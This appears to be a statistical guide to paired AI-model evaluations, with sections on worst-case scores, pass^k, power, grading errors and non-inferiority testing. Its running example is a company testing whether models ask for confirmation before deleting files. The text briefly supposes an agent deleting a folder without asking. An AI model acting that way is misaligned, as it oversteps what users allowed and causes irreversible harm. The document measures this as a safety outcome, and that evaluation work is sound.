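The weights `shared` and `own` add up to at most 1, and changing them doesn't affect either arm's pass rate in any single interface. We can check the code at two settings, using per-interface pass rates of 95% and 90% for the two arms. With both weights at 0, the arms should pass 81.5% and 65.6% of prompts in all four interfaces. With weights that add up to 1, they should pass 95% and 90% of prompts in all four.

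The next table gives this model's results with `shared` at 0. The prompt counts come from numerical integration and the normal approximation, so simulated power will be slightly below 80% at these sizes.

| `own` | Correlation between two of B's interfaces | Worst-case pass rates, A and B | Prompts, worst-case score | Prompts, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.5% and 65.6% | 118 | 108 |
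| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85.6% and 74.1% | about 190 | about 185 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 89.4% and 80.7% | about 260 | about 270 |
| 1 | 1 | 95% and 90% | 432 | 432 |

The correlation between pass/fail marks is lower than the weight, so the company shouldn't enter an observed correlation as `own`. It should adjust the weights until the simulated marks correlate as strongly as the real ones.

Correlation reduces the benefit of extra interfaces for both methods by about the same amount. The company's first evaluation gave correlations of 0.48 and above, so it should plan using the rows near the bottom of this table. Without an estimate of the correlation, the cautious choice is the number of prompts needed for one interface. Setting `shared` above 0 would lower all these figures, because the arms would then fail some of the same prompts.

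### The lowest of several pass rates is biased

The worst variant's measured pass rate also tends to be too low by chance. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 80% in each of five variants, and an evaluator runs 50 prompts through each one. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of five independent rates falls on average 1.16 standard errors below the true rate. The evaluator should therefore expect the worst variant to score about 73%.

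| Variants | Expected lowest rate with 50 prompts | With 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 77.2% |

The bias grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of prompts. Using the same prompts in every variant reduces it, because their difficulty then raises or lowers all the rates together. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected minimum with five variants and 50 prompts is about 75%.

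The worst-case score is an unbiased estimate of how often the model would pass a prompt in every interface on one attempt each. The bias comes from choosing a variant because its result was low and then treating that result as an ordinary measurement.

The largest gap between two arms across interfaces has the same bias. In the company's first evaluation, the largest gap was 15 points, in the chat application. If the true gap were 9.2 points in all four interfaces, the largest measured gap would average about 12 points.

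Medical statisticians meet the same problem when they search for the patients whom a treatment harms or helps most. In simulations, *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) found that the estimated effect in the selected group was 10% to 110% too large, depending on the scenario. Nominal 95% lower confidence bounds were correct in only 14% to 89% of cases, and did worst when samples were small and no group was truly harmed. The remaining patients looked better off than they were. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) adds that the bias depends on how the analyst divides the data, so the largest deviation under one grouping isn't comparable with the largest under another. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't compare one model's worst result over three variants with another model's worst over ten.

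The evaluator can choose the worst interface using half of the prompts and measure it on the other half. The second half isn't used in the choice, so the choice doesn't bias its estimate. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) uses this method to find the patients most at risk from statins. Splitting makes the estimate less precise, but the study recovers some of the precision by averaging over many random splits. The company's 60 prompts are too few to split. The chat application had 11 discordant pairs, so a half would have five or six, and the exact test needs at least six that all favour the same arm for a significant result.

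**A permutation test of the largest gap.** This method uses all the prompts and builds the search for the worst interface into the p-value.

1. Take the largest lead in any interface. For the company, this is the chat application's 10 − 1 = 9 prompts.
2. Swap the labels A and B on whole prompts at random, reversing all four of a prompt's results together.
3. Recalculate the four leads and keep the largest, whichever arm it favours.
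4. The p-value is the share of label patterns that give a largest lead of 9 or more.

Only the 17 prompts that separate the arms matter, so there are 2^17 = 131,072 patterns. Of these, 2,496 give a lead of 9 or more, so the p-value is 0.019. Holm's procedure gave a larger p-value for the same result, 0.047, because it doesn't use the correlation between the interfaces. The null hypothesis of the permutation test, like that of the sign-flip test, is that the arms behave alike on each prompt. The test gives a valid p-value but doesn't correct the inflated 15-point estimate.

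Zhang and colleagues measured the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions, which would look large even if the added text did nothing. To correct for this, they repeatedly drew simulated "with text" results from the runs without text, calculated the loss each time and subtracted the average from the real figure. They describe this as a correction for the noise floor, not an unbiased estimate. They also used separate runs to rank the questions and to measure the loss. An evaluator with repeated runs can apply either method to a worst variant.

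### Every run passes: pass^k

Agent benchmarks use a score similar to the worst-case score called **pass^k**, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task. The name comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that talk to users and call tools. Unlike the worst-case score, which covers different interfaces, pass^k usually covers repeated runs through one.

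If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, pass^k for that task is p^k. An evaluator who has N runs with C successes might estimate this as (C/N)^k, but that is too high on average. Suppose the company runs a prompt five times and wants pass^4, and the true probability of a pass is 0.8. The true pass^4 is 0.41, but (C/5)^4 averages 0.52 over repeated evaluations. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the formula in effect draws runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times. The unbiased estimator is

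C(C, k) / C(N, k)

where, as before, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is the proportion of all sets of k runs in which every run passed. With four passes in five runs, only one of the five possible sets of four is all passes, so the estimate is 0.2. With five passes it is 1, and with three or fewer it is 0. These values average exactly 0.41. If all five runs pass or all five fail, the estimated standard error is zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove that the true probability is 1 or 0.

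The evaluator must calculate the estimate for each prompt and then average the estimates. Suppose a model always passes one prompt and always fails another. Its average pass^4 is 50%, but raising its overall pass rate to the fourth power gives 6%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when runs share conditions such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least as high as the overall pass rate raised to the power k.

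Two recent benchmarks show how large the difference is. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. An attempt succeeds only if the records end up in the correct state, with no unwanted changes. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

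| Benchmark | Model | Single attempt | All attempts succeed | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.1% |
| Coding tasks, 3 attempts | GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Coding tasks, 3 attempts | Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
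| Coding tasks, 3 attempts | Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |

The models handle some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so requiring every attempt to succeed lowers their scores far less than it would if attempts were independent. The floor that made the worst-case score useless at pass rates of 20% and 30% may therefore matter less in real evaluations. The company can check this by counting how many prompts each arm passes in every interface.

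Requiring repeated success can widen the gap between two models or close it. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on single attempts and by 30 points when all 20 must succeed. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.7 by 1.6 points on single attempts, but the two tie when all three must succeed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on the business tasks. The training clearly raised its single-attempt success rate and noticeably raised its rate of repeated success. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from tasks it could already sometimes do.

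Some researchers use similar measures for other purposes. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) proposes a training method for reasoning models and reports worst@k, the lowest score among k responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. With pass/fail scores, worst@k is the share of prompts on which all k responses pass. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports pass^k for every k from 1 to 8, but ranks models by the share of grading criteria they meet, because partial credit separates agents that nearly finish a task from those that fail outright.

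pass^k also gives the company a control for its worst-case score. A model that passes every prompt with probability 0.95, through any interface, has a worst-case score of 81.5% over four interfaces, even though the interfaces make no difference. Four runs through the plain API alone would give the same figure. If B's worst-case score is 73% and its pass^4 through the API is also about 73%, the interfaces add little to B's run-to-run variation. The interfaces matter only if the worst-case score is clearly lower. Running the control would cost the company three more runs per prompt.

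### Should a safety evaluation use the worst-case score?

A worst-case score makes sense when good behaviour in one interface doesn't make up for harm in another. If the model deletes a folder without asking when used as an agent, its good behaviour in the chat application doesn't bring the folder back. People who want to misuse a model can also choose the interface with the weakest safeguards. For such cases, the relevant figure is the share of scenarios in which the model fails in at least one interface. Cao and colleagues make a similar case for worst-prompt performance as a lower bound on what users get. The bound holds only for the wordings or interfaces tested, but the company's four interfaces are all the ones it sells.

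Scoring each prompt by its worst interface gives one exact test with no correction for multiple comparisons, and a developer can't offset a weak interface with strong results on others. It also needs far fewer prompts than testing on a single interface when failures are rare and spread across prompts.

The main argument against scoring each prompt by its worst interface is that most customers use only one. Suppose A fails six of the 60 prompts in each of four interfaces, but a different six each time, while B fails the same nine prompts in all four. A passes 90% in every interface and B passes 85%, so A is better for every customer. But A fails 24 prompts in at least one interface and B fails only nine, so the worst-case scores are 60% for A and 85% for B. This example is extreme, since a model's failures usually overlap between interfaces, but it shows that a significant difference in worst-case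 scores doesn't establish that one arm is worse in any particular interface, or even on average.

The score also ignores how many interfaces a model fails in, once it has failed in one. If A fails a prompt only in the chat application and B fails it in all four interfaces, the prompt counts as a tie. A candidate could therefore become much worse on prompts the baseline already fails without changing the split. Adding interfaces can only lower the score or leave it the same, so a score over three interfaces isn't comparable with one over five.

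The four separate tests fit the release decision better than the worst-case score because the company can decide on each interface separately. They also need about half as many prompts to find a fault confined to one interface. The worst-case score suits a public or regulatory claim about how many deletion scenarios are unsafe in at least one interface. It is a reasonable main test for that claim if both arms pass at least about 80% of prompts in each interface and the list of interfaces is fixed in advance.

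Anyone who reports the worst-interface score should publish the four separate splits beside it. Bofill Roig and Gómez Melis note that a trial may count as negative if the separate outcomes don't support the composite result. If B's worst-case score is 15 points lower than A's, readers need to know whether the drop comes from the agent or from the plain API, which few customers may use.

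## What a small evaluation can and cannot show

A paired evaluation can show an improvement only on prompts that the baseline fails, and a good baseline may fail very few. Some small evaluations therefore can't show a significant improvement however good the candidate is, and the evaluator can often find this out before running them.

### Too few baseline failures

In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested six controllers, programs that ask a model the same question several times or in several wordings and then decide which answer to use. The baseline was the model's single answer to each of 60 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and four of those answers were wrong. A controller that replaced only wrong answers could therefore change at most four results. If it corrected all four, the split would be 4 to 0 and the exact p-value would be 2/2^4 = 0.125. Significance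 at 0.05 takes at least six discordant pairs that all favour one arm, so even a perfect controller could not have reached it.

The argument applies to any paired comparison, because a candidate can gain only prompts that the baseline fails and lose only prompts that it passes. If the baseline fails m prompts, the candidate's best possible split is m to 0, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/2^m. Sethi calls this limit the **error budget**. An evaluator needs at least six baseline failures to show an improvement, or eight with a correction for four interfaces, and the same number of baseline passes to detect a regression.

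A passes between 53 and 56 of the company's 60 prompts, depending on the interface, so B could do worse on most of them but better on only 4 to 7. The table shows the lowest p-value that B could have reached by asking for confirmation every time.

| Interface variant | Prompts that A fails | Exact p if B passes all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain API | 5 | 0.063 |
| System prompt | 6 | 0.031 |
| Chat application | 4 | 0.125 |
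| Agent | 7 | 0.016 |

None of these p-values meets Holm's first cut-off of 0.0125, so even a flawless B could not have produced a statistically significant improvement in any single interface. A developer who ran this evaluation and reported "no significant safety improvement" would have learned nothing about B from that result.

The remedy is to collect more baseline failures. If A fails one deletion request in 12 and the candidate fails none, the evaluation needs 94 prompts for an 80% chance that A fails at least six. With harder scenarios that A fails one time in five, 39 prompts would be enough. Making the scenarios harder based on which ones A failed would introduce the selection bias described earlier.

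Sethi's study had a second problem, which more baseline failures wouldn't have solved. Three of the controllers replace an answer only when rewordings of the question give different answers, and none of them replaced any of the 60 GSM8K answers, so the comparison couldn't test them. Across all six controllers, the only gain was one question. When Sethi sent that question to the service several times with identical settings, the answers varied, so the gain probably came from run-to-run noise. Sethi recommends publishing the number of baseline errors and how often the mechanism under test operated, and admits not applying the error-budget check before running the study.

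A bootstrap interval can hide this limit. In the same study, one controller gained four of 60 simulated household tasks and lost none. Sethi's bootstrap interval for the gain ran from 1.7 to 13.3 points, but the exact p-value for a 4-to-0 split is again 0.125. The interval excludes zero because all four changes were gains, so no redraw could produce a loss, and only about 1.6% of redraws would leave out all four.

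### What 60 prompts can detect

Sethi also calculated how often 60 tasks would reveal a real improvement.

| True gain | Power with 60 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.08 | 157 |
| 10 points | 0.56 | 78 |
| 15 points | 0.90 | 52 |

These figures assume that every change is an improvement, so the power is the probability of getting at least six changes. That assumption fits a controller that leaves correct answers unchanged, but a different model usually fails some prompts that the baseline passes. If the candidate alone passes 13% of prompts and the baseline alone passes 3%, the gain is still 10 points, but the exact power with 60 prompts falls from 0.56 to 0.38. The sample size from Connor's formula rises from 78 prompts to 123.

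Sethi calls 10 points the minimum detectable effect of this design, because six prompts out of 60 is the smallest gap that can be significant. By the usual definition, which requires 80% power, the minimum for 60 prompts is about 13 points, as calculated earlier. A true 10-point gain would go undetected 44% of the time.

### Two other designs near the limit

An evaluator who calculates power in advance can enlarge the design. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out a protocol for testing whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike. In one part, the evaluator sends a model pairs of ordinary requests that differ only in the community they mention, and checks whether it refuses one and answers the other. The two versions of the request serve as the two arms, and the exact test applies to pairs in which the model refuses only one.

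The original plan had 30 such pairs. If 30% were discordant, the test would have nine discordant pairs and would reach 80% power only if about 91% of the refusals in those pairs fell on the same community. Alseelawi and Aljumaily raised the number to 50, which gives 15 discordant pairs at the same rate and lowers the required share to 84%. They still describe this part as a detector of strong asymmetries. If a model refused one community three times as often as the other among the discordant pairs, the test would need about 30 discordant pairs for 80% power, or 60% of the 50.

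Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because they treat the number of discordant pairs as known. Connor's formula gives about 54 pairs for an 84% share at 30% discordance, before any allowance for the exact test. The full set also doesn't exist yet. By October 2026 the team had written 16 refusal pairs, which at the same discordance rate would produce about five discordant pairs, too few for a significant result even if they all went the same way.

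The protocol has two rules for its smaller subsets that would suit any small evaluation. Alseelawi and Aljumaily report an interval but no significance test for a single subject area, and they label any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". They also require every report of "no evidence of an effect" to state the smallest effect the design could have detected. They have not yet run any model, so there are no results to check against these calculations.

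Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used far fewer pairs. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, a Salesforce study, they asked whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could replace human raters in scoring recordings of calls with a voice agent. They damaged good recordings in six ways, such as adding noise or cutting off the loudest sounds, and had the model and three people rate each damaged version on eight qualities. This gave 48 combinations of damage and quality, each with seven or eight recordings. For each recording, they checked whether the model's score fell by at least a point, and whether the average human score did.

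Intervals that treated the model's and the raters' results as separate samples showed significant differences in seven of the 48 combinations. The exact paired test confirmed only two of them. In both, the human scores fell for all eight recordings and the model's for none, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Three of the other five had five discordant pairs, all in the same direction, for a p-value of 0.063. One of these three involved a sampling-rate fault that lowered the raters' clarity scores on five of seven recordings and the model's on none. Missing that fault would be serious for a company planning to rely on the model, but seven recordings are too few to establish that the model misses it.

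A Bonferroni correction for testing 48 combinations would have removed even the two confirmed results. The cut-off would be about 0.001, which requires at least 11 discordant pairs in one direction, and no combination had more than eight recordings. Sayyad and colleagues applied no correction and treat the significant combinations as hypotheses to confirm. They also warn against overinterpreting their main finding, that the model was at least as sensitive as the raters in 45 of 48 combinations. Of those 45, 41 showed no significant difference, which they attribute to low power, not demonstrated equivalence.

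### Significant results from weak designs exaggerate

When a small evaluation gives a significant result, the measured difference is usually too large. The test rejects the null hypothesis only if the observed gap passes a certain size, and in a small sample that size can be well above the true gap. In that case, the result is significant only when chance inflates the observed gap. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

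*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) illustrates the problem of small samples in language research with a comparison of two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer system B. A sample of 100 people would give a significant result more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a significant result in B's favour requires at least 18 (72%) to prefer B, so every such result overstates the true preference.

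The table extends the calculation to evaluations with 60 prompts. The last two columns show the smallest estimate that can be significant and the average of all significant estimates.

| Design | True value | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, 100 people | 65% | 0.83 | 61% | 66.5% |
| Preference, 25 people | 65% | 0.31 | 72% | 76% |
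| 60 prompts, all changes are gains | 15 points | 0.90 | 10 points | 15.8 points |
| 60 prompts, all changes are gains | 10 points | 0.56 | 10 points | 12.7 points |
| 60 prompts, all changes are gains | 5 points | 0.08 | 10 points | 10.9 points |
| The company's planning assumptions | 12 points | 0.50 | 10 points | 16.0 points |

With power at 0.90, the exaggeration is less than one point. At 0.50, the company would on average report a gap a third larger than the real one. A true 5-point gain would look more than twice its size. This bias affects only statistically significant results. The average over all evaluations is correct, which is why publishing only the significant ones is so misleading.

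At very low power, a significant result can also point in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7 times on average and 24% of them had the wrong direction. The guide also describes researchers who plan a second trial around the inflated effect from the first, recruit too few patients and then report that the finding failed to replicate. The company could make the same mistake by planning for a 16-point gap when the real gap is 12. At the same discordance rate, Connor's figure would fall from 96 prompts to 53, and with 53 prompts the exact test would miss the real gap more often than not.

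A significant result from a small sample can greatly overstate the true effect. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses the known fallacy that such a result is more impressive because it had more to overcome. In its example, a researcher compares two groups of 33 people, with 13% power to detect the true difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Only observed differences above 0.49 standard deviations are significant, so no significant result can be close to the truth.

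Card and colleagues found that many published comparisons were too small to reliably detect the gains they reported. They studied GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks then used to rank models. The smallest task had 147 test items, and they estimated that it could detect improvements of about 5.3 points with 80% power. Papers claiming a new best score on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points. Most of the papers they surveyed reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that about 51% of the improvements would have been significant and that only 46% came from comparisons with adequate power.

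Those models are obsolete, but the arithmetic still holds. An evaluator who finds a significant gap with 60 prompts has reasonable evidence of its direction but weaker evidence of its size. To estimate the size, the evaluator needs a fresh set of prompts and should report the result from that set whether or not it is significant.

### Grading errors create and hide discordant pairs

With so few discordant pairs, a handful of grading errors can change the conclusion. If both arms should pass a prompt and the grader wrongly fails one of them, an agreeing pair becomes discordant. If only A should pass and the grader wrongly fails it, a discordant pair disappears. If the grader wrongly marks both arms of an agreeing pair, the pair still agrees.

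Suppose the grader marks 5% of responses wrongly, at random and equally often in both arms. If two responses to a prompt deserve the same mark, their marks will disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. On the company's 49 agreeing prompts, that creates between four and five false discordant pairs on average. Under the planning assumptions, these errors also shrink the measured gap by a tenth, from 12 points to 10.8, and raise the discordance rate from 18% to 24%. Connor's formula then gives about 160 prompts instead of 96. Random grading errors therefore make real differences harder to find, but they don't raise the false-alarm rate if they affect identical arms equally.

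Grading errors that favour one arm are worse. Suppose A and B both ask for confirmation on the same 55 prompts and fail to ask on the other five, but B phrases its questions so that the grader misses 10% of them. The company would see 5.5 discordant pairs on average, all against B. The exact test would find B significantly worse 48% of the time, although it asks on the same prompts as A. As with prompts that favour one arm, a larger sample makes the false difference more significant.

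Graders that compare text with a fixed pattern often make errors in only one direction. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader that accepted only exact matches rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Many of the rejected answers were paraphrases. These errors reversed a comparison between two rules for deciding which answers to trust. A language model used as a grader can also mark the same answer differently on different runs, according to the study. It can therefore make both systematic errors, which can reverse a comparison, and random errors, which can change the result of a close one.

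Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found an even larger effect from a single character. A small Qwen model answered 1,000 GSM8K questions, and the standard grading software offered two filters for extracting the final number. The stricter filter rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. Switching to the more flexible filter raised the measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses. If the other arm in a paired comparison had left out the dollar sign, the strict filter would have produced hundreds of false discordant pairs.

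*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges whose bias either reinforces or opposes a real effect, and finds that tests with a bias correction keep their false-alarm rate under control. The correction combines the judge's scores with a smaller set of labelled examples. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a similar method for certifying that a model's error rate is below a limit. Both its test and a direct test without the judge keep the false-certification rate at the chosen level on average, but either can be wrong in a particular case. In one example, where the true error rate was 41% and the limit was 30%, the test that used the judge certified the model as safe and the direct test did not. In another example from the study, only the direct test certified the model.

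For 60 prompts in one interface, the company doesn't need a statistical correction for grading errors, because someone can read all 120 responses. The reader shouldn't know which model wrote each one. Checking only the 11 discordant pairs would save time but introduce a new bias, since it can remove false discordant pairs but can't find real ones that were misgraded and counted among the other 49.

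### What a non-significant result leaves open

The company's 6-to-4 split in the agent interface, with a p-value of 0.75, does not show that B is as careful as A there. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in models that grade other models, has a good wording for its non-significant comparisons on 400 items, "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect".

Researchers often go on to calculate an evaluation's power from the observed gap. Card and colleagues advise against this. Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value. In the normal approximation, a p-value of 0.20 always corresponds to an observed power of about 25%, and a p-value of 0.50 to about 10%, regardless of the true gap or the sample size.

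The power of 0.50 calculated earlier for a 12-point gap is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the result. The company also can't keep adding prompts until the p-value drops below 0.05, because testing the data repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate.

### What zero failures can show

Safety evaluations often end with no failures at all. Suppose a model fails a proportion f of all deletion requests. The probability that it passes n independent prompts in a row is (1 − f)^n. A failure rate is incompatible with the result, at the 95% level, if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

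f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A model that passes 20 prompts out of 20 could still fail one request in eight. With no failures in 60 prompts, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9%, and a single failure raises it to 7.7%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit from about 60 prompts upwards. Showing at the same confidence level that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests would take 2,995 prompts without a failure.

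The bound assumes that the prompts are independent and represent the requests the company cares about. Running the same 60 scenarios five times gives 300 responses, but the bound for deletion requests in general stays close to 4.9% if the model mostly behaves the same way each time.

The formula also works for paired results with no discordant pairs. Sethi ran a small model on household tasks with and without one of the controllers, and the two runs had the same outcome in all 90 pairs. Treating the pairs as 90 independent observations would give an upper limit of 3.3% on the discordance rate. But the runs covered only 26 distinct combinations of layout, object and goal, so Sethi calculated the limit from 26 and got 10.9%. The difference in success rates can't exceed the discordance rate, so the controller could still have changed the success rate by up to 10.9 points. An ordinary bootstrap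 would have given an interval of zero width.

### Showing that the candidate is no worse

To claim that B is as careful as A, the company has to reverse the usual test. It assumes that B is worse by at least a stated **margin** and looks for evidence against that assumption. This is a **non-inferiority test**. An **equivalence test** also checks the other direction, so it can show that the two pass rates are within the margin of each other. It is usually run as two one-sided tests (TOST).

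With a 5% error rate on each side, both tests can use a 90% confidence interval for the gap:

1. Choose the margin before collecting any data.
2. Calculate the 90% interval for A's pass rate minus B's.
3. B is non-inferior if the top of the interval is below the margin.
4. The arms are equivalent if, in addition, the bottom of the interval is above minus the margin.

In the agent, the observed gap is 3.3 points with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the simple 90% Wald interval runs from −5.3 to 12.0 points. The company therefore can't claim that B is within 10 points of A there, even though the p-value for a difference is 0.75. Its results for the other three interfaces are weaker still.

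These tests remove the reward for small samples. With an ordinary test, fewer prompts make it easier to report no significant difference. With a non-inferiority test, fewer prompts widen the interval and make the claim harder to support. If the arms are truly equal and disagree on a proportion D of prompts, the number needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D / margin² = 6.18 × D / margin²

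The next table uses the company's 18% discordance rate. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance that B passes in all four interfaces, if results are independent across interfaces.

| Margin | Prompts, one interface | Prompts, all four interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 110 | about 190 |
| 5 points | about 450 | about 760 |
| 2 points | about 2,800 | about 4,800 |

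With 60 prompts, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is 13.6 points, so the company's evaluation could at best have shown that B was not dramatically worse. These figures assume that the two arms perform equally well. If B is really 2 points worse and the margin is 5 points, the true difference is only 3 points from the margin, and the number of prompts needed rises from about 450 to more than 1,200.

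### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest loss of care the company would accept in exchange for B's other advantages, regardless of how many prompts it can run. One way to choose it is to count how many skipped confirmations it would allow. Under the planning assumptions, A skips confirmation on 8% of deletion requests, or 80 in every 1,000. With a 5-point margin, B could skip it on up to 130 and still count as no worse. With a 10-point margin, B could skip it on up to 180, more than twice as many as A, and few people would call that no worse. A margin that is small compared with A's own failure rate is much more convincing, but the number of prompts needed quickly rises into the thousands as the margin shrinks.

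If the company can't run enough prompts to test against a margin it could defend, it should report the interval and not claim that B is no worse. Widening the margin to fit the data makes the test meaningless. The company should also compare every new version with the same reference model. If it compares each version only with the previous one, and each is 4 points worse but passes with a 5-point margin, the fifth new version will be 20 points worse than the original.

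### Certifying compressed models within 2 points

Singh applied equivalence testing to compressed models, which store their numbers with less precision to reduce running costs. Developers often describe these models as practically identical to the originals. Singh collected 1,707 published question-by-question comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and used their discordance rates to calculate how many questions are needed to certify equivalence within 2 points.

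The sample size from Singh's formula above gives 80% power for a non-inferiority test but only about 60% for an equivalence test, because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends. An equivalence test needs about 1.39 times as many questions for 80% power when the models are equal. The table gives the number of questions for both tests at each benchmark's median discordance rate.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh's figure | Questions for 80% power in an equivalence test |
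|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GPQA needs the fewest questions of the three even though it is the hardest, because the number needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how difficult the questions are. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number needed for each benchmark.

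About 71% of the comparisons Singh collected were inconclusive. They showed no significant difference but had too few questions to certify equivalence within 2 points. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal behaviour. In one comparison on 198 geography questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. The two accuracies were identical and the exact p-value was 1, but about a third of the results had changed. Pass rates on deletion requests could likewise be equivalent even if B asks for confirmation in some situations where A doesn't and deletes files without asking in others where A does ask.

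Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. In an early version of the analysis, Singh used the largest loss each source reported as that source's margin, but later withdrew this because a measured loss is an outcome, not a standard set beforehand. With a uniform 2-point margin, only one of the 11 claims Singh could assess had too few questions by Singh's formula, and even that verdict depended on the assumed discordance rate. Without the question-by-question results, though, no outsider could run the equivalence test, even for the evaluations that were large enough.

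## Pilots, early looks and prompts added later

The exact power calculation needs a discordance rate. The company's only evidence for its rate of 18% is 11 discordant pairs among 60 prompts. An evaluator with no earlier data has to guess the rate or estimate it with a **pilot**, a small trial before the main evaluation.

### How little 20 prompts reveal

Suppose a pilot has 20 prompts and the arms disagree on four of them. The estimated discordance rate is 20%. An exact 95% interval comes from two binomial sums:

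- The lower end is the rate at which four or more discordant pairs would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is 5.7%.
- The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is 43.7%.

The arms might therefore disagree on anywhere from one prompt in 17 to nearly one in two. At the estimated disagreement rate of 20%, Connor's formula gives a sample size of 107 prompts for detecting a 12-point gap. The table shows what happens if the company runs 107 prompts but the true rate is different.

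| True discordance rate | Power with 107 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.96 | 63 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 107 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 162 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 216 |
| 43.7% | 0.47 | 236 |

Enlarging a pilot makes its estimate of the rate more precise, but only slowly. The company's 11 out of 60 gives an interval of 9.5% to 30.4%. Estimating a rate near 20% to within 5 points either way takes about 250 prompts, which is more than the main evaluation would need at that rate.

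A pilot is an even worse guide to the gap. With four discordant pairs among 20 prompts, the measured gap can only be 0, 10 or 20 points. The company should keep the 12-point gap it chose as the difference that matters. It should use the pilot only to estimate the discordance rate and to find faults in the prompts and the grader.

The cautious approach is to calculate the sample size for several discordance rates and plan for one near the high end. Alseelawi and Aljumaily did this for their 50 planned pairs of requests about Iraqi communities. At 12% discordance, the test has 80% power only if 96% of the one-sided refusals fall on the same community. At 50% discordance, 77% is enough. These splits correspond to gaps of 11 and 27 percentage points between the communities' refusal rates, so the higher discordance rate requires a larger gap for the same power.

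### Reviewing the sample size without seeing who is ahead

The evaluator can also adjust the number of prompts partway through. In a **blinded sample-size review**, they run some of the prompts, count the discordant pairs without learning which arm each one favoured, and use the count to set the final number. They then run one exact test on all the prompts at the ordinary cut-off.

Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, worked out the procedure for a trial of two operations for childhood glaucoma, in which a child's two eyes form a pair. Applied to the company's pilot, it runs as follows:

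1. Estimate the discordance rate from the count. Four out of 20 gives 0.20.
2. Keep the gap chosen beforehand and work out the share of discordant pairs that A would win, which is 0.5 + gap / (2 × rate). Here that is 0.5 + 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.80.
3. For each possible number of extra prompts, average the exact test's power over the number of further discordant pairs they might produce, counting the four that already exist.
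4. Choose the smallest number of extra prompts that gives 80% power, up to a maximum set in advance.

The result is roughly 95 more prompts, or 115 in total. If the arms had disagreed on eight of the first 20 prompts, the total would have been above 200.

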